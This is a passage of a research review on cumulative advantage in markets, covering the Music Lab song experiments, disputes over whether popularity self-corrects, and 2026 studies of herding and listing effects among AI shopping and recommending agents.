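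Salganik and Watts calculated how accurately a hypothetical record executive could forecast every song's share in one of the ranked-list worlds. The error is the sum of the gaps between forecast and actual shares, and can range from 0 to 2. Guessing that all 48 songs will do equally well gives an error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent world, the equivalent of perfect market research, lowers it to 0.65, an improvement of only 16 percent.

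That figure understates the effect of appeal. No song got more than 3.6 percent in the independent world, so a forecast based on those shares would be far off even if the most appealing song won every time with 15 percent. The remaining error reflects both luck and enlarged leads. Salganik and Watts also averaged each song's rank over the eight influence worlds of each experiment, and the averages from the grid and the ranked list had a correlation of 0.93. Over many reruns, then, the same songs tended to do well in both layouts, though a real song gets only one run.

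In spring 2005 the researchers repeated the ranked-list experiment with only two influence worlds and one independent world. The 2,930 participants were older, more often male and more international. Inequality in the influence worlds was about the same as before, but different songs did well. With the earlier, mostly teenage audience, the acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked-list worlds. With the new audience it came fifth and sixth. Success with one audience was almost useless for predicting success with the other, reducing the forecast error by 2 percent in one direction and increasing it by 3 percent in the other.

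Unpredictability seemed to be lower in this group, although two worlds provide little evidence. Salganik and Watts suspect that participants were more patient. Those in the influence worlds played an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier ranked-list experiment, so a good song was less likely to go unheard.

### Turning the ranking upside down

In the original experiments, popular songs were often also appealing, which makes it hard to measure the effect of popularity alone. Salganik and Watts therefore falsified the download counts in a further experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. They swapped the counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second most and second least popular, and so on. New participants then used the site as before, and their downloads were added to the false totals.

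Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) report in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* that some songs went on to earn the popularity that the researchers' false counts had given them. The best songs eventually recovered. Across the market, popularity matched appeal less closely than it would have without the false counts, and participants downloaded fewer songs in total.

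Both the recovery and the loss make sense if counts affect what people try more than what they keep. Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of the Music Lab data by Krumme and colleagues, who found that social influence acted only on the choice of which song to play. Once people had heard a song, its count no longer affected whether they downloaded it. A good song at the bottom of the list got few plays but turned many of them into downloads, so it could climb. A poor song at the top wasted many people's time. Since the median participant in the original experiments played just one song, a wasted play often meant no download at all. (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, used the same distinction in simulations where a ranking that took quality into account raised total downloads.)

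### Whether popularity corrects itself

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt disputes a strong reading of the Music Lab, in which early luck locks in and quality stops mattering. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) points out that social influence alone is not enough for this, because an inferior option keeps its lead only if new buyers choose it at least as often as earlier buyers did. This is the same comparison with the diagonal that decides the outcome in the urn models.

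In van de Rijt's example, 15 percent of people would choose option A if they decided alone, but by chance 95 percent of the early buyers chose it. If later buyers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55 percent of the next wave choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If both waves are equally large, A's total share is now 75 percent, so 45 percent of the third wave choose it. A's share keeps falling even though its popularity still makes buyers more likely to choose it.

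Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies in which researchers had made an inferior option look popular, and found that people's choices were moving back toward the better option in all six. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants repeated the error 37 percent of the time when the actors were unanimous, but only 9 percent of the time when a single person before them gave the right answer, so a chain of such participants would soon return to the right answer.

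However, wrong majorities did not last in an experiment by Goeree and colleagues that closely resembles the cascade model. Groups of 20 or 40 people guessed, one after another, which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. Each person saw one ball privately and could see all the earlier guesses. Perfectly rational participants would have started a cascade, but these participants trusted their own ball too much to keep following a wrong majority. This overconfidence makes individuals somewhat less accurate, but their guesses keep giving the group new information.

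None of these studies was long enough to show a full recovery, so van de Rijt ran a new one, with seven choices and more than 200 people for each. In every trial the better option ended up firmly in the lead.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated van de Rijt's test on the Music Lab data. They split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the ranking in the independent world. From the earlier half to the later, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. It rose in all eight grid worlds and seven of the eight list worlds, so popularity moved toward appeal in all but one world.

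This is good evidence against the idea that popularity becomes less related to appeal over time. It is weaker evidence that unlucky songs recovered their lost popularity. The test compares ranks, so a song could return to second place and still have only a third of the winner's downloads. Each half is also noisy, since an average world had only about 17 to 21 downloads per song. If the songs' shares spread out over time, as they do when leads grow, the noise affects the ranking less, and the correlation can rise without any displaced song catching up.

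Ormerod and Glass used the same data to argue nearly the opposite, that the winner is visible almost from the start. They wait until downloads become lopsided, which they define as the average song having over 10 percent more downloads than the median song, and then predict that the leading song will win. In the ranked-list worlds, downloads became lopsided after about 4 to 6 percent of the total. The leader at that point won in four of the eight worlds, and in at least two more the eventual winner was tied for the lead, which is far better than guessing among 48 songs. In the grid worlds, the rule never picked out the winner alone, though it included the winner in a tie three times.

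Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, report that nearly the same rule succeeded much more often, in 90 percent of ten ranked-list worlds, including the two with the older audience. This is hard to reconcile with Ormerod and Glass's own tally, in which the rule succeeds outright in five of those ten worlds, and in seven or eight if ties count. Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod's comparison of early downloads with appeal is more useful. Among the top five songs in each world, appeal explained less than half of the variation in final share, while the share after 15 percent of the market's run explained about 80 percent. Early share has an advantage partly because the final total includes the early downloads.

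Hashemi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the first 30 participants in each world only with those who came after them. With the grid, later shares had a correlation of 0.32 with the early participants' choices and 0.74 with appeal. With the ranked list, the correlations were 0.72 for early choices and 0.56 for appeal. The grid result shows that the choices of 30 teenagers are a poor guide to what 700 will like, so early choices predicted the outcome in the ranked list mainly because they helped to cause it.

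These findings do not actually contradict one another, and the simple model that Colbaugh and colleagues use shows why. Let f be A's current share of sales, π the share it would have if nobody could see the counts, and β the weight that buyers give to their own taste:

P(A) = βπ + (1 − β)f

In Van de Rijt's example, π is 0.15 and β is 0.5, and in the urn where one buyer in ten tosses a coin, π is 0.5 and β is 0.1. As in that urn, A's share eventually returns to π whenever β is above zero. The remaining gap after n sales is proportional to 1/n^β, so the speed depends heavily on β. Suppose π is 0.15 and 95 of the first 100 buyers choose A. If later buyers give half the weight to their own taste, A loses its majority after about 520 buyers in total. If they give it a tenth of the weight, A keeps its majority until about the 390,000th buyer. An observer who stopped at the 700th buyer would call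 the first market self-correcting and the second locked in, although both follow the same rule.

Van de Rijt can fairly claim that no experiment of this kind has shown permanent lock-in among people, and that good options tend to recover. It is also fair for Salganik and colleagues to claim that, after 700 participants, luck still strongly affected which options were ahead and by how much. They observed that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end and concluded that more participants would probably not have changed the results, whereas van de Rijt thinks the correction was still under way. Both could be right, because cumulative totals change very slowly once they are large. Borghesi and Bouchaud's estimates of how strongly people imitated in each layout also suggest that the layout matters more to this dispute than the choice of statistic.

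Van de Rijt's argument applies only when popularity affects just people's opinions, and an unpopular option remains as easy to find and as valuable to own as a popular one. A marketplace that shows buyers only a few of its sellers, chosen partly by past sales, does not meet that condition.

### Animals, opinions and a null result

Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of "ganimals", imaginary animals that an image generator made by blending two real ones. Each visitor voted for their favourites in one of 16 worlds. Half of the worlds hid the votes, while the rest showed each picture's vote count and enlarged the picture as its votes increased. The researchers also compared a scrolling list with a "cloud" that showed all the pictures at once, which gave four conditions with four worlds each.

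The result was similar to the Music Lab's. In the list layout, visible votes raised the Gini coefficient from about 0.62 to 0.70 and raised the average difference in a picture's share between two worlds from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The effect persisted in the cloud layout, so it does not depend on people scrolling down a ranked list.

The study was small, however, with 549 voters instead of the planned 1,000, or about 34 per world, because the pandemic reduced the publicity that the researchers had counted on. They had specified the inequality analysis in advance but changed the measure of unpredictability afterwards, so the unpredictability result deserves less weight. Even the worlds with hidden votes had some feedback, because every world gave half of its places to pictures that had already won votes. The comparison therefore measures what visible votes add to a market that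 already favours past winners.

Visitors had also recorded whether each creature had eyes, legs or scales, so Epstein and colleagues could see which features each world came to favour. Most worlds favoured animals with a head, eyes and a nose, but several worlds with visible votes came to prefer underwater creatures that had none of these. The researchers regard this as a benefit because it let unusual tastes develop that the average visitor would have voted down.

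Macy and colleagues applied the design to politics in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), asking participants to take positions on policy issues. Hashemi and colleagues, whose paper Macy also co-wrote, report that chance variation in the early choices led the two parties' supporters to swap positions on some issues from one world to another. Political opinions involve group loyalty as well as judgment, so the mechanism may differ from that in a market, but both outcomes depend on a few early movers.

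Antenore and colleagues found no sign of social influence when they ran a version with 10 songs in a supervised computer lab. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people had enough time to try all 10 songs, so they didn't need a shortcut for choosing among them. This is plausible because it fits both the finding that counts affect what people try and the lower unpredictability among the patient listeners of 2005. But the lab study also differed in that an experimenter was watching, and nobody has varied the number of options alone to find out which difference mattered.

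### Where a song differs from a supplier

Music Lab downloads were free, so people had little reason to look further than the first song that caught their attention, and the median participant downloaded nothing. A firm about to spend money may inspect more options, which would weaken the feedback, or it may feel safer with a supplier that thousands of others have used, which would strengthen it. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be much stronger in real cultural markets because of advertising, reviews and media attention, but they did not test this.

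The songs also had no prices or capacity limits, so the experiment lacked the forces that might return orders to a neglected supplier. All 48 songs started together with a count of zero, so none faced the severe form of the cold start problem, entering a market against a rival with 4,000 sales.

People choose music partly so that they can talk about it with others who listen to it. Salganik and Watts mention both this motive and the more familiar one of using popularity as a sign of quality, but their design cannot separate the two. The social motive has no obvious counterpart when the product is shipping boxes.

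The experiments also have no measure of quality apart from preference, so when a less appealing song wins, nobody can say that its listeners made a mistake. A carrier, by contrast, can be judged by whether it delivers on time. Records of late deliveries could help buyers correct an early error faster than download counts do, although the greedy-learning model shows that they can also drive buyers away from a good supplier after one bad order. The Music Lab could not test either effect because it showed participants download counts but not star ratings.

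Music Lab participants heard each song before deciding whether to download it, and this free trial allowed the best songs to recover from a false ranking. A buyer usually has to place an order to find out how a supplier performs. A supplier at the bottom of the list therefore cannot easily show that it is better, and it may recover more slowly than the songs did or not at all.

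## The same experiment with AI agents

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues published a version of the Music Lab in which AI agents replaced the teenagers. It is an unusually direct test of cumulative advantage among agents, because earlier agents in each population produced the popularity counts that later ones saw, and each market ran eight times from the same start.

### The design

Language models may have read about the original songs during training, so the researchers used the music generator Suno to write 48 new ones. The agents got the titles, such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Helium Strings", and lyrics of about 150 words, but no audio. Each agent also had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, because copies of one model would otherwise have differed only by chance.

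Each agent took one turn. It chose four titles, read their lyrics, and said yes or no to recommending each song to others. Each yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

The researchers tested 13 models and built 17 separate worlds for each:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without counts.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents displayed the counts, but shuffled the titles again for every agent (the shuffled list).
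- Eight more worlds of 720 agents displayed the counts and put the most recommended songs at the top (the ranked list).

This adds up to 168,480 agents. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1. The other eight included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

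Agents that respond to one another are not independent observations, so the number of agents overstates the amount of evidence. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, found that 30 rounds of conversation changed how copies of a model answered even an unrelated personality questionnaire. They concluded that each interacting population counts as one observation. By that standard, the song experiment has 208 observations in all. For each model, 16 of them have visible counts, as many as in the two main Music Lab experiments combined.

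### How far the counts moved the agents

To measure how far visible counts moved a market away from the agents' own preferences, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let pᵢ be song i's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, and qᵢ its share when they don't:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The counts multiplied each song's share by pᵢ/qᵢ. D is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, with more weight on songs that received more recommendations. It is zero if the counts changed no song's share.

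Suppose two suppliers each get half the orders when the counts are hidden. If visible counts change the split to 60:40, D is 0.02, and if they change it to 90:10, D is 0.37. The second shift in market share is four times as large as the first, but the divergence is 18 times as large. Comparing populations by multiples of D therefore makes the differences sound larger than they are in market share.

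The agents' average divergence was about nine times the human figure with the shuffled list and about four times with the ranked list. Ranking raised the agents' divergence by about 65 percent. These figures imply that it raised people's divergence nearly fourfold, which is why the multiple was smaller with the ranked list.

Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with the shuffled list and 3.2 times as far with the ranked list. With the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three Gemma models, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. The non-reasoning models' average divergence was 1.62. If this was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical recommendation went to a song whose share was about five times what it was when the counts were hidden.

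Unpredictability, U, shows that the counts did not always push agents toward the same few songs, a pattern that could also have produced divergence. With the ranked list, U averaged 0.029 for the non-reasoning models and about 0.015 for the reasoning models, against a maximum of 0.042 for 48 songs. At those levels, turning one world's results into another's would mean moving about 70 percent of all recommendations to different songs for the non-reasoning models and about 37 percent for the reasoning models, compared with about 7 percent when the counts were hidden.

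On average, the reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people, and the non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people when the list was shuffled, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people when it was ranked.

The table gives averages for each group. Its first four rows are correlations between songs' shares of recommendations, or of downloads for people.

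| | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity and intrinsic appeal, shuffled | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Popularity and intrinsic appeal, ranked | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 choosers and all later ones, shuffled | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| First 30 choosers and all later ones, ranked | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Rise in Gini coefficient over hidden counts, shuffled | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
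| Rise in Gini coefficient over hidden counts, ranked | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

For people, "shuffled" refers to the Music Lab's grid.

The Gini coefficients also show a shared preference. With the counts hidden, they averaged 0.53 for the reasoning models and 0.40 for the others, compared with about 0.2 for people. The reasoning models reached 0.72 with the ranked list, so most of their inequality was present even when agents couldn't see the counts. Someone who saw only the 0.72 would probably attribute far too much of the inequality to herding.

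Shared preference also makes the correlations with the first 30 agents harder to interpret. If agents have similar tastes, the first 30 will choose like the later ones even without feedback, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of feedback. Comparing the early choices with intrinsic appeal as predictors of later popularity is more informative. The early choices predicted it better than appeal did for 12 of the 13 models with the shuffled list (all but GPT-5) and for all 13 with the ranked list. For Gemma 3 4B with the ranked list, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the early choices and only 0.12 with appeal. Shared taste cannot explain that gap, since appeal measures the same taste with 1,440 agents instead of 30.

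The agents' markets also showed little of the self-correction found in the Music Lab, where popularity moved toward appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. In the same test with agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero with the ranked list. In the simple model that mixes a buyer's own taste with the crowd's, the agents seem to have given their own taste very little weight. Correction might then be too slow to see among 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that a longer run could reveal it. The test is also less reliable in very unequal markets, because it compares the ranks of all 48 songs, and chance largely decides the order of songs that hardly anyone recommends.

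### What weakened the effect, and what did not

Shuffling the titles did not prevent cascades. Every model's recommendations differed significantly from its independent choices even when a song's position was unrelated to its count. A marketplace that listed suppliers in random order but still displayed "4,000 sold" would give agents the signal that influenced their recommendations in this experiment.

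Ranking the songs by count increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models and unpredictability in 12 of the 13, but the reason is unclear. When the counts were hidden, most models chose about equally often from all 48 positions, so they had no general habit of picking from the top. Visible counts may have created such a habit, or the prompt may have drawn attention to popularity by telling agents that the list was sorted by count. The researchers suggest listing the least popular songs first, so that position and count would influence choices in opposite directions.

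Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, did not make the market more predictable. With the ranked list, the non-reasoning models' average divergence rose from 1.62 at a temperature of 1.0, the setting in the main experiment, to 1.75 at 0.7, and their unpredictability rose from 0.029 to 0.031. This makes sense if a model's most probable answer is to pick the songs with the highest counts, because more agents give that answer at a lower temperature.

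Letting agents preview 12 songs instead of four weakened the effect in absolute terms but did not remove it. With the ranked list, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.024 to 0.020, and in 11 of the 13 models. Relative to chance variation, unpredictability rose from 8.6 to 13.0 times the level with hidden counts, because that baseline fell even more. The baseline presumably fell because each agent could recommend more songs. The absolute figures matter more to a supplier than this ratio.

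The shortlist matters because an agent knew little about the songs when it made one. It saw only each song's title and count, and a title like "Helium Strings" is little help in predicting whether a jazz lover will like the song. Reading more lyrics gives songs with low counts a chance to be judged on their lyrics instead. But the counts are still visible at that step, so they could influence that judgment too.

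### Capability and conformity

More capable models tended to be less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 with the ranked list and −0.55 with the shuffled list, though with only 13 models the second was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051). For unpredictability relative to chance, the correlations were −0.73 with the ranked list and −0.72 with the shuffled list.

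These correlations do not separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models also had much higher scores on average (32 against 11). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano are both reasoning models with the same low score of 19, but with the ranked list, only DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model. Reasoning did not lead DeepSeek-R1 to ignore popularity, which came up in its written reasoning in every log.

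De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found almost the opposite in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. They gave each of 50 agents one of two meaningless opinions at random, then repeatedly showed a randomly chosen agent the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. No prompt told the agents to agree. Groups using Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models, reached full agreement in every run, while groups using the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

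A simple formula fits nearly all of these models. Let m be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, so that m runs from −1 to 1:

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of majority-following, and h is the agents' own bias toward A, which is zero when the labels are meaningless. With h = 0, a small majority tends to grow when β is above 1 and to shrink when β is below 1. The threshold β = 1 corresponds to r = 1 in the urn models, because near an even split β measures how steeply the chance of choosing an option rises with its share.

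The two studies may disagree because one gave agents more to judge than the other. If the options are meaningless, a capable model can still read a list of 49 opinions correctly and join the majority, while a weaker model answers erratically. If the options have content, a capable model can judge them itself and has less need to follow the crowd. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) offer some support for this in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They showed 12 models unanimous wrong answers to questions that had a correct answer. When the models reasoned step by step, larger models conformed less (a rank correlation of −0.78), and so did models that were more accurate when answering alone (−0.66). Without written reasoning, both relationships were weaker and could have been due to chance.

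If this explanation is right, better models would rely less on sales counts when choosing between carriers with clearly different delivery records. But they might follow the counts more consistently than weaker models do when choosing between two identical packing tapes.

A later study fits this explanation less well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and still report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely. But they switched off reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in any of their nine models that had a reasoning mode. The agents also saw only the names of the opinions, without arguments or evidence.

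That study also measured how strong an agent's own preference must be to overcome an established majority. By its formula, when β is 2, a large majority for the less-liked option can persist even if agents facing an evenly split group would choose the other option 74 percent of the time, and when β is 3, the figure is 93 percent. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where such a majority can persist, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

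De Marzo and colleagues also took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. On one topic, the whole group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Fake early orders for a supplier could work similarly, though they would probably fail against a rival that agents strongly prefer.

### When agents do not follow the crowd

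*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and also saw how earlier trades had moved its price. Four language models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51 percent. Information cascades accounted for 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the trend.

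The agents choosing songs had no private signal as good as the traders', and a song did not become more expensive as its count rose. Either difference could explain why the traders resisted the crowd. The traders were also partly wrong to resist it, because they ignored past trades even when these contained useful information. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to decide optimally, the models followed the crowd when doing so was profitable, though still not readily.

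A price does not always stop feedback either. In the simulated asset market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders based their forecasts heavily on recent returns, and during bubbles they described strategies such as chasing momentum.

Chance can also matter less in larger populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents meet in random pairs and try to pick the same word from two options. In small populations, chance events early on often decided which word won. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, sometimes one that individual agents had initially disfavoured. That size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

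The song markets stayed unpredictable with 720 agents, well within that range, so size alone might explain the difference. But memory probably matters too. Each agent in the word game remembered only its last five meetings, so the effects of early chance events dropped out of its memory, whereas a cumulative sales count retains them.

### How far to trust the agent populations

Agents' choices can depend on details unrelated to the question under study, such as the order in which options appear. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran five classic experiments on 12 open-weight models. Swapping the order of two possible actions changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. In a naming game, agents that all saw the candidate names in the same order seemed to agree on one almost without negotiating.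 When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Bin Tareaf concludes that societies of such agents support only exploratory claims.

The song experiment avoids this trap because it shuffled the titles and measured each model's preferences separately. Another objection may still apply. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that when a prompt states how many others chose each option, models can recognize a classic conformity experiment and behave as they think the researcher expects. When a round-table discussion replaced the stated numbers, the odds that agents changed their opinions were still about 1.5 times as high with group influence as without it. The objection also matters less for suppliers than for theories of human behaviour, because real marketplaces do state how many others chose each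 option.

Other evidence of conformity deserves less weight. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55 to 65 percent of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but their prompts told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) report social influence among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents, but their data are observational, so it is harder to tell influence from similarity between connected agents.

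Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the song experiment. Its weakest part is the comparison of agents with people, because people heard music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded what they liked, while agents read lyrics, had to preview exactly four songs and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a version in which people do the agents' task. The comparison between visible and hidden counts is much stronger because the model, songs and task stayed the same.

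### From songs to suppliers

Like the Music Lab, the agents' song markets had no prices, capacity limits or objective measure of quality. A purchasing agent would usually have some evidence about price and delivery, and the work on capability suggests that this evidence should weaken conformity.

The task may have encouraged agents to use the counts. They had to decide what to recommend to others, and other agents' recommendations are reasonable evidence of what others like. An agent that buys boxes for one firm has less reason to care about general taste, although it may still treat the counts as evidence of reliability. Who made the earlier choices could also matter. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models accepted a group's wrong answers more often when the prompt called its members "scientists" or "judges"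 than when it called them "kids" or "chatbots". A count of purchases by hospitals might therefore influence an agent more than the same count from anonymous buyers.

Each song market ran on a single model. This is somewhat realistic, since one shopping agent, Muse, placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November 2026. Mixed populations of models remain untested. Models with different tastes might spread the early choices over more suppliers, but if they all responded to counts, they could still amplify a lead that one supplier gained by chance.

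None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026. If the trend with capability continues, newer models should herd less on a task this simple, as Hashemi and colleagues expect. They also warn that susceptibility could rise again if agents take on harder tasks, talk to one another or have incentives to agree.

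## Tests of how a single agent chooses

In the song markets, visible counts changed what agents recommended, but those agents had no prices or delivery records to weigh against the counts. A test of a single agent can include both. Researchers write the listings, change some details at random and ask the agent to choose. Its choice doesn't affect what the next agent sees, so there is no feedback to produce cumulative advantage. But the test can measure how steeply a supplier's chance of an order rises with its record. In the mathematical models, that steepness determines whether the market ends in an even split or a monopoly.

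### Randomized shop listings

In a real shop, the product with the most reviews is often also good, fairly priced and near the top of the page, so an agent could buy it for any of these reasons. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues separated them in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator).

The agent sees eight products of one kind, such as toothpastes or office lamps, in two rows of four. It must buy one for a typical customer who has stated no requirements. Before each trial, a program shuffles the positions and alters every listing at random. Prices typically move by up to about 30 percent, and review counts by a factor of up to about 2.7 in either direction. A 4.5-star rating can end up between 4.1 and 4.9. One product gets the "Overall Pick" badge, which is the shop's own endorsement, and others carry a "Sponsored" tag or a low-stock warning.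 Over thousands of trials, each product appears with high and low review counts and in good and bad positions. If agents buy it more often when the review count is high, the count must be the cause.

The researchers summarized the choices with a conditional logit, a standard formula in economics. It gives each listing i a score U and makes the chance of a purchase proportional to the exponential of that score:

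P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

Uᵢ = θᵢ + β₁ ln(reviewsᵢ) + β₂ ratingᵢ + β₃ ln(priceᵢ) + effects of badges and position

The constant θᵢ represents the product's own appeal. The table shows the fitted formula's results for a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10 percent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
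| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models favored lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. The platform's influence through badges and placement was surprisingly large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller that gained the badge could more than double its price and keep its share of purchases. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller that moved up a row could do the same.

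The models also favoured different columns, with GPT-4.1 preferring the leftmost and Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle. Position still affected choices when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the effect did not come from how a web page looks. In the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place and the other two models favoured the first. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

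These figures date from 2025. Besbes and colleagues have since extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product. Some older models did badly at these tasks. GPT-4o, for example, failed 72 percent of the time to choose a listing rated 0.1 star higher than otherwise identical ones, sometimes explaining that it had picked the "standard" option. But strong position effects remain and still differ between providers and versions.

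### How steeply choices rise with the review count

In the power rule, a supplier's chance of the next order is proportional to its past sales raised to the power r. If reviews accumulate in proportion to sales, the coefficient on log reviews, β₁, equals r, because exp(β₁ ln n) equals n to the power β₁. The coefficient was 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1.

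All three values are below 1. If review counts were the only feedback, equally attractive suppliers would therefore drift toward equal shares regardless of early luck. The drift would be slow for GPT-4.1, whose agents would have to place about fourteen times as many orders as before to halve a lead, compared with about three times as many for Claude Sonnet 4.

Feedback of this strength would still enlarge real differences. Suppose agents are 20 percent more likely to choose supplier A than supplier B when both have the same number of reviews. Supplier A ends up with twice B's sales under GPT-4.1's exponent and about 1.4 times B's sales under Claude Sonnet 4's.

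However, the exponents come from established products. Two toothpastes in one of the test listings had 44,311 and 47,933 reviews, and the effect of tripling such a number is weak evidence about the difference between having no reviews and having ten. Taken literally, the formula gives a supplier with no reviews no chance of being chosen, but the experiment did not test that case.

Ratings work differently, because they record how orders turned out and a large number of sales does not by itself raise them. They can correct an early error, but they can also badly hurt a newcomer, because one bad order lowers an average of ten reviews far more than an average of 4,000. A supplier with nine five-star reviews and one one-star review has an average of 4.6. If one more of those ten orders had received one star, the average would be 4.2. By the fitted formula, that difference cuts the odds of a purchase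 by about 86 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 88 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96 percent with GPT-4.1.

This is close to the greedy buying that led customers to abandon a better newcomer in the mathematical models, but it may overstate the danger. The formula gives a tenth of a star the same weight whether the rating comes from ten buyers or 4,000, so it cannot show whether the agents penalized a low rating less when it came from only a few buyers.

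### Favourites that no record explains

In the same shop, agents often concentrated their purchases on one or two products and never bought some of the others, even though every product appeared in every position. This pattern came from the products' own features, such as their names and descriptions. It was not a cold start problem, in which a product nobody buys gathers no reviews, because the agents had no memory of earlier trials and the shop did not update its counts.

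A model update can change these preferences abruptly. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, so the researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products. Although the sellers had changed nothing, the most-bought brands of office lamp and toilet paper were both different, and the Fitbit Versa's market share fell by about 25 percentage points. The model's slight aversion to the top row also became a clear preference for it.

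Sellers can also change which products agents favour. Besbes and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only true features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points of market share among GPT-4.1 agents after the rewrite put "Large" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" near the front of its title. With the same title, it gained 5.3 points among Claude Sonnet 4 agents and showed no reliable gain among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

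### What a claim of popularity is worth

A seller can also announce its popularity in the product description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such claims are worth as a percentage of the product's price. They showed an agent two pairs of headphones, or two coffee machines, with matching prices, ratings, numbers of ratings and specifications. One description had an extra sentence claiming that the product was popular. The researchers then gradually raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For example, if this happened when the price was 13 percent higher, the sentence was worth 13 percent of the original price. Each product appeared first in half of the trials, and each carried the sentence equally often.

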